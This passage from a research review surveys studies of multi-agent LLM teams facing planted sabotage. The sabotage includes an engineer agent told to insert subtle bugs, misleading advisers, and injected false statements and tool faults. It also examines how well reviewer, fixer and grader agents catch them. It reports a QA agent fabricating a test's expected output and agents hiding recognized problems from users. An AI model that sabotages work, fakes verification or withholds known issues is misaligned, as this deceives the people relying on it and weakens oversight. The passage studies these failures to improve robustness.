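| Gemma 3, 1B | 36.59 | 35.37 | 35.37 |
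| Gemma 3, 4B | 62.80 | 54.88 | 59.15 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 84.15 | 56.71 | 78.66 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 84.15 | 60.37 | 81.10 |
| Qwen 3.5, 0.8B | 23.17 | 23.17 | 23.17 |
| Qwen 3.5, 2B | 61.59 | 59.15 | 61.59 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4B | 84.15 | 81.71 | 84.76 |
| Qwen 3.5, 9B | 91.46 | 70.73 | 92.07 |
| Qwen 3.5, 27B | 97.56 | 43.90 | 96.95 |

Without a Fixer, the faulty engineer barely lowered the scores of the smallest models, which fail most problems anyway. The largest Qwen model followed the instruction to add bugs so well that its chain scored lower than the 2B model's. Adding the Fixer brought the larger model's chain back to within one problem of its normal score. With an honest engineer, the Fixer changed scores by little more than a point in either direction.

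Model size doesn't fully explain recovery, since the 9B Qwen chain recovered completely and the 27B Gemma chain did not. The prompts also affected how much damage the faulty engineer did. With MetaGPT's original, wordier instructions, it reduced the largest Qwen chain's score to 58.54% instead of 43.90%, and the Fixer again restored it.

McAllister and colleagues also examined the bugs that survived. In the four chains with 9B parameters or more, the faulty engineer caused failures on 212 problems without the Fixer and 19 with it. In seven of the 19, all from Gemma models, the QA engineer approved the bad code. In one of these, it made up a test, writing down the expected output as if the program had produced it, although the real output was different. In 11 cases, the QA engineer reported a problem but the Fixer's version still failed. For example, the QA engineer correctly reported that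 one program mishandled repeated prime factors, but the Fixer left that part unchanged and added an unrelated shortcut.

The largest Qwen chain lost only one problem, the last of the 19. The QA engineer had found the bug, but its report happened to contain the phrase that signals "no issues". The controlling program found that phrase and skipped the Fixer.

These counts suggest that the larger models had more trouble repairing errors than detecting them. But the scores don't measure how selectively the QA engineer objected. The largest Qwen model solves nearly every HumanEval problem by itself, so a Fixer running on it would restore most of the score even if the QA engineer objected to every program. McAllister and colleagues expect subtle bugs in large codebases to be harder to fix in a single round.

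### Whether reviewers keep pace with error-makers

Huang and colleagues found that a stronger model did more damage when told to make subtle errors. Across coding, mathematics, translation and text evaluation tasks, AutoTransform lowered the teams' average score by 11.4 points with GPT-3.5 and 18.2 points with GPT-4o. The researchers explain that GPT-3.5 agents gradually lost track of the instruction to make errors and corrected their work when teammates asked, whereas GPT-4o agents followed the instruction more faithfully.

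In coding alone, the difference is smaller:

| Coding score, percent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 64.73 | 81.70 |
| AutoTransform | 44.85 | 58.49 |
| AutoInject | 39.15 | 60.15 |

AutoTransform lowered the GPT-3.5 teams' score by 19.9 points and the GPT-4o teams' by 23.2. As a share of the undisturbed score, the loss was slightly smaller for the GPT-4o teams, at 28% compared with 31%. In the AutoInject row, GPT-3.5 wrote the injected errors in both columns, so only the teams changed, and the loss shrank from 25.6 points to 21.6. Stronger teams coped better with errors from the same source, but much of that advantage disappeared when the faulty agent became stronger too.

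McAllister and colleagues got a more favourable result by adding a reviewer whose report led to a repair. They conclude that a model's ability to correct sabotage kept up with its ability to commit it at every size they tested, but leave open whether this holds above 100 billion parameters. AutoTransform may also have tested subtle errors unevenly. When McAllister and colleagues tried it with GPT-3.5, some of the instructions it wrote asked for misspelled names and broken indentation, which are easy to spot, and some led other models to refuse. They used a single set of handwritten instructions instead. Current models also catch most planted flaws in larger programs. In *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three reviewers caught between 85% and 91% of 1,088 flaws planted in real software.

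Errors that a model makes unprompted may be harder for reviewers to catch than planted ones. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Stronger models' mistakes were harder to detect. One 72B Qwen model rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by a small Llama model, but only 17% of those by a newer 32B Qwen model. The weaker models often contradicted themselves, while the stronger ones carried an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument. A stronger reviewer helped on problems of medium difficulty but made little difference on hard ones.

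A saboteur on HumanEval can usually produce the right answer but deliberately gives a wrong one, and a reviewer running on the same model can work out the right answer too. When a problem is too hard for a model, a reviewer of the same strength may well make the same mistake. This would explain why checkers almost eliminated the damage in McAllister and colleagues' experiment but missed most of a strong model's wrong solutions in mathematics.

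However, models can recognize some of their own unprompted errors. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers asked models to review their own code after a formal proof tool had confirmed that it contained a security flaw. The models recognized the code as vulnerable in 70 of 89 cases.

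## Fifteen kinds of fault in three agent teams

Tool calls are an exception to the usual finding. In the MAS-FIRE experiments by Jia and colleagues, agent teams recovered about equally well from malformed calls and from well-formed calls with wrong values. But with false statements planted in the agents' output, one team solved less than half of the tasks it had solved without them.

### Teams, faults and measures

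The experiment used three teams, each tested with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3, a weaker open model. Both are older than the leading models of late 2026. These are the teams' scores without faults, in percent:

| Team | Task | Number of tasks | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Writing Python functions (HumanEval) | 164 | 99.0 | 89.0 |
| Table-Critic | Answering questions about tables | 400 | 87.0 | 78.3 |
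| Camel | Shopping in a simulated online store | 251 | 37.8 | 33.0 |

Table-Critic works in a loop. A generator answers the question and shows its reasoning, and a judge checks the answer. If the judge finds a mistake, it triggers a round of criticism and correction.

The 15 faults cover much more than the two kinds of error in the coding experiments:

| Where the fault is | Faults |
|---|---|
| Planning | Plan that cannot be carried out; essential information missing |
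| Memory | Earlier messages lost; input too long for the model |
| Reasoning | False statement |
| Tool calls | Wrong tool; wrong value; malformed call |
| An agent's setup | Confused role; blind trust in a teammate |
| The user's instructions | Contradictory; vague |
| Message traffic | Messages sent in circles; duplicates; messages to unrelated agents |

Only MetaGPT received all of them. Camel received nine and Table-Critic eight.

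The robustness score takes the tasks a team completes when undisturbed and gives the share it still completes with a fault present. Jia and colleagues report the three process measures (response, repair and final success) separately for four levels of response. The mechanism level covers features built into the team, such as automatic retries and critique loops. The rule level covers fixed program logic, such as code that discards duplicate messages. The prompt level depends on an agent's written instructions, and the reasoning level depends on the model's own inferences. Several levels can respond to the same fault. Four of the researchers developed the categories by reading logs, and GPT-5 then labelled the remaining logs.

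### Malformed calls and wrong values

The mechanism level responded to malformed calls and wrong values in 99% or 100% of tasks and fixed the call every time. The paper's lower figure of at least 85% also covers a third fault, choosing the wrong tool.

The table shows how often the team went on to complete the task, in percent, with planted false statements for comparison:

| Team | Model | Malformed call | Wrong value | False statement |
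|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | GPT-5 | 93 | 92 | 45 |
| MetaGPT | DeepSeek-V3 | 97 | 96 | 23 |
| Camel | GPT-5 | 69 | 77 | 61 |
| Camel | DeepSeek-V3 | 82 | 71 | 71 |
| Table-Critic | GPT-5 | 99 | not tested | not tested |
| Table-Critic | DeepSeek-V3 | 95 | not tested | not tested |

In MetaGPT, the two tool faults did almost the same damage. In Camel, wrong values did more damage than the other fault with DeepSeek-V3 and less with GPT-5. Each difference is ten tasks or fewer, and they nearly cancel out.

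An example in the paper suggests why the wrong values did so little harm. A user asks for a silk scarf, and the agent writes a correct order. The injector changes "silk scarf" to "wool socks" before the order reaches the shop. The shop replies with an error, "wool socks not found". The agent compares this with the user's request, sees that it should have ordered a silk scarf, and sends the original order again.

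The injector changed the outgoing call but not the agent's knowledge of the request. Once the error came back, the agent only had to write its original call again, rather than find a wrong value that everyone else had accepted. The fault was semantic, but the agent learned about it from a returned error, much as a compiler may have reported the syntax errors in Self-collaboration.

An agent may fail to recover even when it sees an error message. In the paper's unsuccessful version of the example, the agent believes the message, decides that the user might accept a wool scarf instead, and orders one.

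Jia and colleagues credit error feedback and automatic retries for the high scores, but they don't report how many of the wrong values produced an error. The order for wool socks, for example, would have gone through if the shop had stocked them. In MetaGPT, the models did more than resend calls. Reasoning-level responses were more common for wrong values (75% of tasks with GPT-5 and 90% with DeepSeek-V3) than for malformed calls (55% and 77%). In Table-Critic, the built-in mechanism handled every malformed call without a reasoning-level response.

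### When the tool reports no error

If the error message explains the result, wrong values should do more harm when the tool accepts them. Gurram found a large increase in wrong answers then. Other researchers have tested the related case in which the call is correct but the tool returns wrong data.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, planted four faults in 24 multi-step tasks and ran six models, including DeepSeek-V3. Three of the faults produced an error message. The fourth returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60%. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They reported a problem in 26.8% of comparable trials without a fault, so the 58.8% probably overstates how often they noticed the wrong value. Detection rates for the three faults with error messages were within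 a percentage point of one another, although the faults required different repairs.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) separates noticing a fault from being able to repair it. In its tests, a simulated tool failed only on its first use, returning either an error or well-formed but wrong data, such as a negative number of items in stock. Repeating the call would solve the problem in either case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0% of tasks when the tool worked, 49.0% when it returned an error and 5.75% when it returned wrong data. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71.25%, 59.75% and 6.75%.

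These models did better when the prompt included a warning about possible failures. Gemini's score with wrong data rose from 6.75% to 43.25%, and Claude's from 5.75% to 27.75%. Kraishan added a line asking two Claude Haiku 4.5 models to check whether each result was what they expected, and found no improvement: detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. A general request to check may be less useful than a warning that tools can fail, though the two studies also used different models and tasks.

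Recovery also depends on whether a retry can work. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, based their faults on failure reports from public software projects. About 71% of the faults were explicit errors, but 91% were permanent, so the tool kept failing when the agent called it again. The average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Failed tool calls in MAS-FIRE were easier to recover from if the injector left the second call alone, as it did in the scarf example.

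### False statements in the agents' output

GPT-5-mini planted false statements by replacing a fact with a plausible falsehood, removing a qualifier such as "likely", or inventing a step in the reasoning. MetaGPT's robustness score was 45.34% with GPT-5 and 23.29% with DeepSeek-V3.

The mechanism level responded in 42.2% of tasks with GPT-5 and only 5.5% with DeepSeek-V3. The percentages correspond to these numbers of tasks:

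| | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a false statement | 161 | 146 |
| Mechanism responded | 68 | 8 |
| Solved after a response | 47 (69%) | 7 (88%) |
| Mechanism did not respond | 93 | 138 |
| Solved without a response | 26 (28%) | 27 (20%) |

Most of GPT-5's advantage came from getting a response more often. When the mechanism did not respond, the two models' results were much closer.

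Jia and colleagues describe the mechanism level as independent of the agents' reasoning. Yet with the same team design, changing the model raised the response rate from 5.5% to 42.2%. The researchers say that GPT-5 compared the information it received with the original task, which remained available in MetaGPT's shared message pool. A model probably had to detect a conflict before the built-in process could respond to it. By contrast, a tool rejects a malformed call whichever model wrote it.

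The paper also reports that reasoning-level tolerance was activated in 100% of tasks with a false statement. The rate would be 100% even if no agent noticed anything, because only behaviours with no mark count as no activation, and all six behaviours listed for false statements have a mark. One of the six is to "fully" accept and act on the misinformation, which the paper marks as an activation that failed to solve the problem. The marking also varies between faults. "No corrective behavior" counts as a failed activation for an unworkable plan but as no activation for a faulty tool call.

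The share of false statements fixed at the reasoning level is more informative, though it still measures repair rather than detection. In MetaGPT, it was 42% with GPT-5 and 11% with DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 solved 23% of the tasks, so some succeeded without such a fix. Some of the planted changes may have been harmless, since removing "likely" from a true statement doesn't make it false.

Camel did much better. With GPT-5 it fixed 46% of the falsehoods and completed 61% of the tasks, and with DeepSeek-V3 it fixed 59% and completed 71%. Jia and colleagues explain that Camel's false information came mainly from outside the team, such as from corrupted web content, so an agent could correct it by looking again. This would also explain why the stronger model had no advantage.

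Camel's scores may also be hard to interpret because its results vary from run to run. Without faults it solved only about a third of the shopping tasks, and it might fail some of those on a second fault-free run. Kraishan found that two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Camel kept between 61% and 82% of its successes under five different faults, including a confused role and missing information. If it normally repeats about 70% of its successes, several of those faults did little damage. A second fault-free run would have shown how many it repeats, but Jia and colleagues ran each task only once.

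### A judge told to trust its teammate

In one condition, the researchers told Table-Critic's judge to trust the generator unconditionally and not to verify its output. They then planted errors in the generator's reasoning. With GPT-5, Table-Critic still solved 22 of the 348 tasks it had solved before (6.32%). With DeepSeek-V3, it still solved 221 of 313 (70.61%).

Jia and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5 being more obedient. They say its judge followed the corrupted instruction and accepted the errors, while DeepSeek-V3's judge often disobeyed the instruction and challenged the errors.

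The process measures support part of this account. The critique loop started in 14% of tasks with GPT-5 and 82% with DeepSeek-V3, and ended in success in 44% and 86% of those tasks. Multiplying the two rates gives almost exactly the robustness scores:

- GPT-5: 0.14 × 0.44 = 6.2%
- DeepSeek-V3: 0.82 × 0.86 = 70.5%

Nearly all the successes therefore came from tasks in which the judge started the loop despite the instruction. But GPT-5 also did worse after the loop had started, and the judge's failure to start the loop cannot explain that.

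The paper says the judge accepted the errors without starting the loop in about 93.68% of GPT-5's failures. That number is 100 minus 6.32, so it appears to be the share of all tasks that failed. The other rates suggest the loop never started in roughly nine out of ten failures, so the paper's conclusion still holds.

A more serious gap is that Table-Critic was never given false statements without its judge also being told to trust them, so some of GPT-5's misses might have happened anyway. The other two teams, MetaGPT and Camel, provide a rough comparison. Both scored 0% with either model when an agent was told to trust its teammate, so DeepSeek-V3's supposed disobedience did not help them. When they received false statements without that instruction, they kept 23% to 71% of their successes.

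Greater obedience also fits only some of the results for confused roles. With these corrupted instructions, GPT-5 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 in Table-Critic (79.31% against 91.05%) and Camel (61.05% against 69.88%), but better in MetaGPT (31.68% against 23.97%).

*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) also found that greater capability doesn't protect a judge from misplaced trust. It tested judges that can investigate before giving a verdict, and a single plainly worded cue overturned many of their correct verdicts on all five datasets. The proprietary models' most common failure was to collect the right evidence, state the correct conclusion and then change it to match the cue. They changed their verdicts more often when they investigated more.

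Models can also become less vigilant without being told to trust anyone. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), agents could pay to verify a teammate's work. The four more capable models of the six tested checked a teammate about 60% to 85% less often if it had proved reliable than if it had no history. This was often sensible, because checking had a cost, and the agent that came to trust fastest did best in every scenario with setbacks. But an error from a teammate with a good record may get less scrutiny as a result.

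Iannillo and colleagues compared the 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions of an open model and found no clear effect of size on how well it withstood tool faults. The larger version kept no greater share of its fault-free score. MAS-FIRE shows that the better model was not always more robust, but it cannot isolate the reason because GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 differ in much more than size.

### Linear chains and critique loops

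Jia and colleagues conclude that critique loops neutralized over 40% of the faults that caused linear workflows to collapse. Their clearest example is a plan that cannot be carried out. MetaGPT, which passes work down a chain, kept 55.90% of its successes with GPT-5 and 43.84% with DeepSeek-V3, while Table-Critic kept more than 89% with both. Table-Critic's mechanism level responded in 100% and 92% of tasks, compared with 21% and 12% for MetaGPT's, so its critique loop probably explains much of the difference.

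The researchers also credit the loop for Table-Critic's high scores when an agent had a confused role, but the evidence for this is weaker. The mechanism level responded in only 10% of those tasks with GPT-5 and 12% with DeepSeek-V3. Most of the time, the agents seem to have kept doing their original jobs despite the bad instructions, which left the loop little to correct.

The chain sometimes did better. MetaGPT kept more than 90% of its successes when a message lacked essential information, because later agents could find it in the shared message pool. Camel, which has no such pool, kept about 67%. The teams in all these comparisons also did different jobs, and a bad plan may do more harm to a Python function than to an answer about a table, whatever the team's structure.

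Zhou and colleagues tested how different team structures handle message faults on the same tasks. With faults, flat teams completed 53.0% of tasks, sequential teams 3.3% and hierarchical teams 3.2%. Switching to a flat structure made 19.3% to 27.0% of failed tasks succeed, while switching the model did so for 0.2% to 4.5%. Almost all of the flat teams' advantage came from faults at the point where one agent hands its evidence to another for a final decision. In flat teams, the deciding agent could get the evidence by another route. When faults occurred at the two earlier stages tested, the structures performed almost identically.

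A second route or a critique loop helps only if somebody uses it to challenge the work. *TeamBench* (2026) gives agents separate planning, working and checking roles, and its checkers had a false-accept rate of 49.4%. Some approved a submission without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the worker's claim to have finished instead of comparing the result with the requirements.

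## A misleading adviser in engineering calculations

In most of the experiments so far, nobody defended the faulty work that the reviewer received. *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* (Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a teammate argues for the wrong answer. A "leader" agent had to solve a problem with help from an adviser that was secretly instructed to steer the leader to a wrong result. The errors were almost all semantic. In the main version, the leader accepted the wrong result in 43% of trials, even though its instructions included a warning about misleading advice.

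Both agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The leader explained the problem, the adviser replied, and they could continue for up to five rounds. When the leader announced a preliminary decision, the program told it to reconsider the whole conversation and either confirm the decision or list its remaining doubts. Each trial had one of three outcomes:

- misled: the leader's final answer matched the adviser's false one
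- rejected: the leader gave any other final answer
- no decision: the leader gave no final answer within five rounds

The researchers ran almost every version 30 times. They chose this number after a 100-trial pilot in which the mix of outcomes had settled by the 26th trial.

### The pipe problem

The main problem asks how much pressure water loses to friction in a pipe 10 m long and 0.1 m wide, flowing at 0.01 m/s. Engineers calculate this with the Darcy–Weisbach equation:

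pressure loss = f × (length ÷ diameter) × (density × speed² ÷ 2)

The friction factor, f, depends on how the water flows. In smooth, orderly flow, called laminar flow, f is 64 divided by the Reynolds number (Re). The leaders treated flow as laminar when Re was below 2000.

- Reynolds number: density × speed × diameter ÷ viscosity = 1000 × 0.01 × 0.1 ÷ 0.001 = 1000
- length ÷ diameter: 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100
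- density × speed² ÷ 2: 1000 × 0.0001 ÷ 2 = 0.05

The adviser claimed that f is always 25/Re. The two formulas give these results, in pascals (Pa):

- correct: f = 64 ÷ 1000 = 0.064, so the loss is 0.064 × 100 × 0.05 = 0.32 Pa
- adviser's: f = 25 ÷ 1000 = 0.025, so the loss is 0.025 × 100 × 0.05 = 0.125 Pa

The false answer is 61% too low, but the formula has the right structure and the units work out. To find the error, the leader has to know that the number should be 64.

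The leader responded very differently in two dialogues in the appendix by Wiesmeier and colleagues. In one, it wrote down the equation and the definition of the Reynolds number but calculated neither, and asked for advice on the friction factor. The adviser proposed 25/Re, saying that this avoided the need to check whether the flow was laminar. The leader replied that the formula was valid only for laminar flow, found that Re was 1000, concluded that it could use the formula, and gave a final answer of 0.125 Pa. Checking for laminar flow could not have exposed the error, because the correct formula also requires it. When the program asked the leader to reconsider, the leader found everything consistent with laminar flow.

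In the other dialogue, the leader had already used 64/Re to calculate 0.32 Pa in its first message. When the adviser proposed 25/Re, the leader calculated 0.125 Pa for comparison, said this was too low and kept its own formula. Both leaders used the same model and instructions, so the first one could probably have produced the correct formula too. But these are only two examples, and the researchers did not count how often leaders solved the problem before hearing the advice.

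The adviser misled the leader in 13 of the 30 trials (43%). The leader rejected the false answer in 14 (47%) and reached no decision in three (10%). The researchers report wide 95% confidence intervals, 20% to 70% for the misled rate and 20% to 73% for the rejection rate. The exact method described in their article gives a somewhat narrower interval for the misled rate, about 25% to 63%. Most of the other versions change one thing about this baseline, so an unusual set of 30 baseline trials would distort many comparisons.

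Rejecting the false answer also doesn't guarantee a correct one. Of the 14 leaders that rejected it, 12 solved the problem.

### Overt and subtle errors

The researchers then tried other problems and other false claims. The last column gives correct answers as a share of all trials, calculated from the researchers' rejection and correctness rates. All figures are percentages.

| Problem | Adviser's claim | Misled | Correct |
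|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe | 25/Re instead of 64/Re | 43 | 40 |
| Beam | Formula for a square cross-section | 3 | 53 |
| Beam | Formula for a triangular cross-section | 7 | 27 |
| Beam | Bending axis swapped | 53 | 20 |
| Beam, load direction spelled out | Bending axis swapped | 39 | 32 |
| 8 + 13 | 20 | 7 | 90 |
| 8 ÷ 13 | 0.614 instead of 0.615 | 50 | 40 |
| Matrix product | Right numbers, in a column instead of a row | 7 | 93 |
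| Eigenvectors of a matrix | One minus sign missing | 13 | 80 |
| Bridges, starting point | Wrong island | 7 | 93 |
| Bridges, full path | Wrong opening moves | 40 | 37 |

The beam problem gives the clearest comparison, because the task stays almost the same and only the false claim changes. A rectangular beam sticks out from a wall with a weight on its free end, and the leader must calculate how far the end sinks. The answer depends on a quantity called the second moment of area, which describes how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending. With height h = 100 mm and width b = 50 mm, the formulas give:

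| Formula | Deflection |
|---|---|
| Correct, bh³ ÷ 12 | 0.38 mm |
| Square, h⁴ ÷ 12 | 0.19 mm |
| Triangle, bh³ ÷ 36 | 1.14 mm |
| Swapped axis, hb³ ÷ 12 | 1.52 mm |

The swapped axis misled the leader most often, even though its result is the furthest off, at four times too large. The formulas for a square and a triangle contradict the word "rectangular" in the problem, but the swapped formula is correct for the same beam lying on its side. It is probably harder to catch because the leader has to work out which way the load bends the beam. The leader was misled 39% of the time when the load's direction was spelled out, compared with 53% when it wasn't, but chance could easily explain that difference.

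The subtler error, the swapped axis, led to only slightly fewer correct answers than the triangle formula. Leaders rejected the triangle formula in 27 trials but solved the problem in only eight of them. They rejected the swapped axis in 12 trials and solved the problem in six. GPT-4o mini evidently makes other mistakes on this problem, but there was no run without an adviser, so it is unclear how many of them the discussion caused.

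The division problem is different because the error is tiny. Eight divided by 13 is 0.61538..., so 0.614 is about 0.2% too low. In the published dialogue, the leader wrote out the exact value and asked whether to mention that the decimals repeat. The adviser said that 0.614 was good enough, and the leader agreed, apparently treating the difference as rounding. This trial counts as misled, even though the leader had the information it needed to object.

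Other small errors seldom got through. The false eigenvector was [1, 2] instead of [1, −2]. Multiplying an eigenvector by its matrix must give a multiple of the same vector, but multiplying [1, 2] gives [6, 8], so one short calculation exposes the error.

In the bridge problems, the leader had to cross every bridge between four islands exactly once. In one, the adviser's starting island had two bridges while two others had three. Such a route has to start at an island with an odd number of bridges, so counting them is enough to reject the adviser's claim. In the path problem, the adviser's opening (A to B to C to B to C) uses all three bridges between B and C and leaves two bridges between A and B out of reach, but the leader has to follow all four moves to see this. The two problems also use different maps and ask for answers of different lengths, so subtlety may not be the only reason for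 the difference.

Wiesmeier and colleagues label errors as overt or subtle but do not score subtlety. They call an error overt if the formula or method is clearly wrong, and subtle if it resembles the correct solution and differs only in a value that takes domain knowledge to spot. They class the triangle formula as overt, although it fits their definition of subtle because its only error is a 36 where there should be a 12. Other experiments rank wrong answers by how close they are numerically to the correct one, but that would not predict the beam results either.

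The amount of work needed to expose an error fits the results better, except for the division problem, where the leader seems to have tolerated the error. But this explanation was also proposed after the results were known. Testing it would require ranking the errors by this measure before running any trials.

### Warnings and long answers

The leader's instructions made a large difference to results on the pipe problem. In the first four rows of this table, the researchers removed the warning or replaced it with another sentence. The figures are percentages of trials.

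| Leader's instructions | Misled | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 100 | 0 |
| The answer is crucial for humanity's future | 87 | 10 |
| The adviser has unconventional ideas | 87 | 10 |
| The adviser tends to overlook details | 70 | 30 |
| Beware of misleading advice (baseline) | 43 | 47 |
| The adviser has been wrong before | 20 | 63 |
| Baseline warning, no request to be concise | 13 | 80 |
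| As above, but be authoritative | 0 | 87 |

Without a warning, the leader accepted the false formula every time. Telling it the stakes were high helped little, probably because this gave it no reason to doubt the adviser.

Removing the sentence "Keep responses concise" raised the rejection rate from 47% to 80%, with the warning unchanged. The researchers assume that a leader allowed to write longer replies is more likely to solve the problem itself before the adviser speaks. The two dialogues fit this explanation, but a leader with more space could also examine the adviser's formula more fully afterwards.

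The wording of the task had a similar effect. In the baseline, the user told the leader that its team had a problem to solve, and asked it to suggest a solution and seek advice. When the user gave only the question about the pipe, the misled rate fell to 13%. The researchers think mentioning a team encourages the leader to cooperate. The bare question may also have prompted the leader to calculate the answer straight away.

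The adviser's style also affected how often it misled the leader. Of 18 variations, only the claim that the formula was valid just for this special case misled the leader more often than the baseline (63%). Invented references, flattery and aggression all did so less often.

These results can't show whether a warning makes the leader better at telling good advice from bad, because the only adviser was always misleading. A leader that rejected all advice would have a perfect record. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, also tested the Challenger and Inspector on work without injected errors.

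### Who speaks first

The researchers also gave the leader several advisers, some of them honest, who spoke in a fixed order.

| Order of advisers | Misled (%) |
|---|---|
| Honest, misleading | 0 |
| Misleading, honest | 30 |
| Honest, misleading, misleading | 0 |
| Misleading, honest, misleading | 27 |
| Misleading, misleading, honest | 10 |
| Honest, misleading, honest | 10 |
| Misleading, honest, honest | 47 |

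With the same mix of advisers, the leader did better when an honest one spoke first. The researchers call this a first-mover effect and compare it to anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they hear. Another explanation is that when an honest adviser speaks first, the leader already has 64/Re to compare with the false formula.

*Beyond Inefficiency* (2026) suggests that speaking first is a more general advantage. In its simulations, the model that spoke first won significantly more than half of the debates, whichever side it argued. Both explanations could apply to the pipe problem.

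The number of misleading advisers had no consistent effect. Two misleading advisers without an honest colleague succeeded in only 10% of trials, compared with 43% for one alone. The researchers suggest that the pair supported each other too obviously. Teams with five advisers failed to reach a decision in 43% to 57% of trials.

The researchers also report that leaders with only honest advisers did worse than some leaders with both honest and misleading ones, because the warning made them keep looking for a misleading adviser who wasn't there. This would be the study's closest measure of false alarms, but its full results table has no figures for these teams.

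Labels on the advisers could make a false claim more persuasive. When misleading advice came both before and after honest advice, calling the advisers experts raised the misled rate from 27% to 60%, and giving them names raised it to 70%. Hiding who said what raised it to 77%. When the honest adviser spoke first, expert titles and names made almost no difference. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that authority labels made models more likely to choose the endorsed answer whether it was right or wrong.

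### Stronger leaders and newer models

GPT-4o never accepted the false pipe formula in 30 trials. Neither did o3-mini, a small OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, in 30 trials at each of three levels of reasoning effort.

| Leader | Misled | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (baseline) | 13 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
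| o3-mini, medium effort | 0 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 0 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

GPT-4o rejected the false formula but gave a wrong answer in 11 trials, which the researchers don't explain. They also tested GPT-4o and o3-mini as leaders only on the pipe problem, so these models might still accept the swapped beam axis.

Stronger advisers did not succeed more often. With GPT-4o mini as the leader, a GPT-4o adviser succeeded in 13% of trials and an o3-mini adviser in 17% to 37%. By contrast, *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) found that more capable misleading peers lowered an agent's accuracy further. The pipe adviser had to defend a formula that the researchers had chosen, so a stronger model could not choose a more convincing error.

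Much newer models still follow bad advice on other tasks. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added plausible but wrong user suggestions to six existing benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 6% to 16% of its original score, depending on the benchmark, and GPT 5.5 lost 16% to 24%. The largest loss was 46.7%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro on terminal tasks. A general warning reduced that loss to 18.3% but did not change the same model's loss on one set of software repairs. Models most often followed wrong suggestions because they accepted them as fact without examining them.

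Wu and colleagues also found that agents behaved like the leaders in the division problem on a larger scale, in simulated customer service. Agents recorded a disagreement with the user in their private reasoning in 92% of conversations on average. Three Gemini models did not tell the user about the problem in 23% to 34% of the conversations where they had recognized it.

### Solving first as a safeguard

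If a leader resists bad advice better when it already has its own answer, developers could have every agent work out an answer separately. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that does this. Six models from 2026 chose between online listings, selected a safe change to a program, or looked for a safe download, while a GPT-5 adviser made suggestions. A malicious adviser lowered their success rate by an average of 40.6 percentage points, and a helpful one raised it by 19.9.

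The models could tell good advice from bad when asked. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the malicious adviser's recommended actions at −0.47 on average and the helpful adviser's at 0.54. The researchers conclude that the models trusted the adviser too readily and seldom evaluated its advice without being asked.

Their system splits the decision into separate queries:

1. One query extracts the recommended action from the advice.
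2. A second rates where that action would lead, without seeing the adviser's argument.
3. A third chooses an action without seeing the advice at all.

A program then uses the rating to update a trust score for the adviser. If the two actions differ, it follows the adviser only if the trust score is higher than the agent's usual success rate. With the researchers' settings and a starting trust score of 0.5, the score after a first favourable rating v is:

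trust = 0.5 + v² ÷ 4

The helpful adviser's average rating of 0.54 gives a trust score of 0.57. An agent that normally succeeds 70% of the time would therefore ignore the advice. It would follow a first suggestion only if it rated that suggestion above 0.89.

This explains why the system also made helpful advice less useful. It recovered 36.4 of the 40.6 points that agents lost to a malicious adviser, but removed 17.2 of the 19.9 points they gained from a helpful one. In both cases, the agents scored about as well as they did without an adviser. Simply warning them that the advice might be manipulative recovered about half as many points (18.1) but removed almost as many (15.6).

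Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, found a similar trade-off with 23 open models. Each model answered questions alone, then answered again after being told that several peers agreed on a different answer. When the peers were wrong, the models gave up 22.8% of the answers they had gotten right alone on a broad knowledge test and 71.0% on a factual recall test.

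Instructions that helped models keep correct answers also made them reject more corrections. On the knowledge test, the strongest earlier method raised the share of correct answers that models kept by 7.9 points but lowered the share of corrections they accepted by 15.3 points. The one exception was asking models to reason through the question before answering. In subjects where they could reliably work out the answer, this raised the share of correct answers they kept by 7.2 points and the share of corrections they accepted by 9.6 points. Reasoning did not improve both measures on hard science questions or factual recall.

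A reviewer's own answer can also be wrong. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues found that models checking a solution tend to work out their own answer for comparison. In 39.1% of the cases where these models rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, the checker had made a mistake in its own working. GPT-4o mini would risk rejecting correct solutions to the beam problem in this way, since it often got the problem wrong even after rejecting the adviser's formula.

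## Language-model graders tested on spelling, grammar and facts

A grader only scores an answer or chooses between two, whereas an objection in an agent team can lead someone to repair the work. Developers use graders' results to rank and improve models. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested five language-model graders with a benchmark called FBI. On average, the graders missed more than half of the planted errors. Contrary to the usual finding, GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest grader in most of the tests, penalized spelling errors less often than false facts and much less often than wrong calculations.

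### How FBI plants and scores errors

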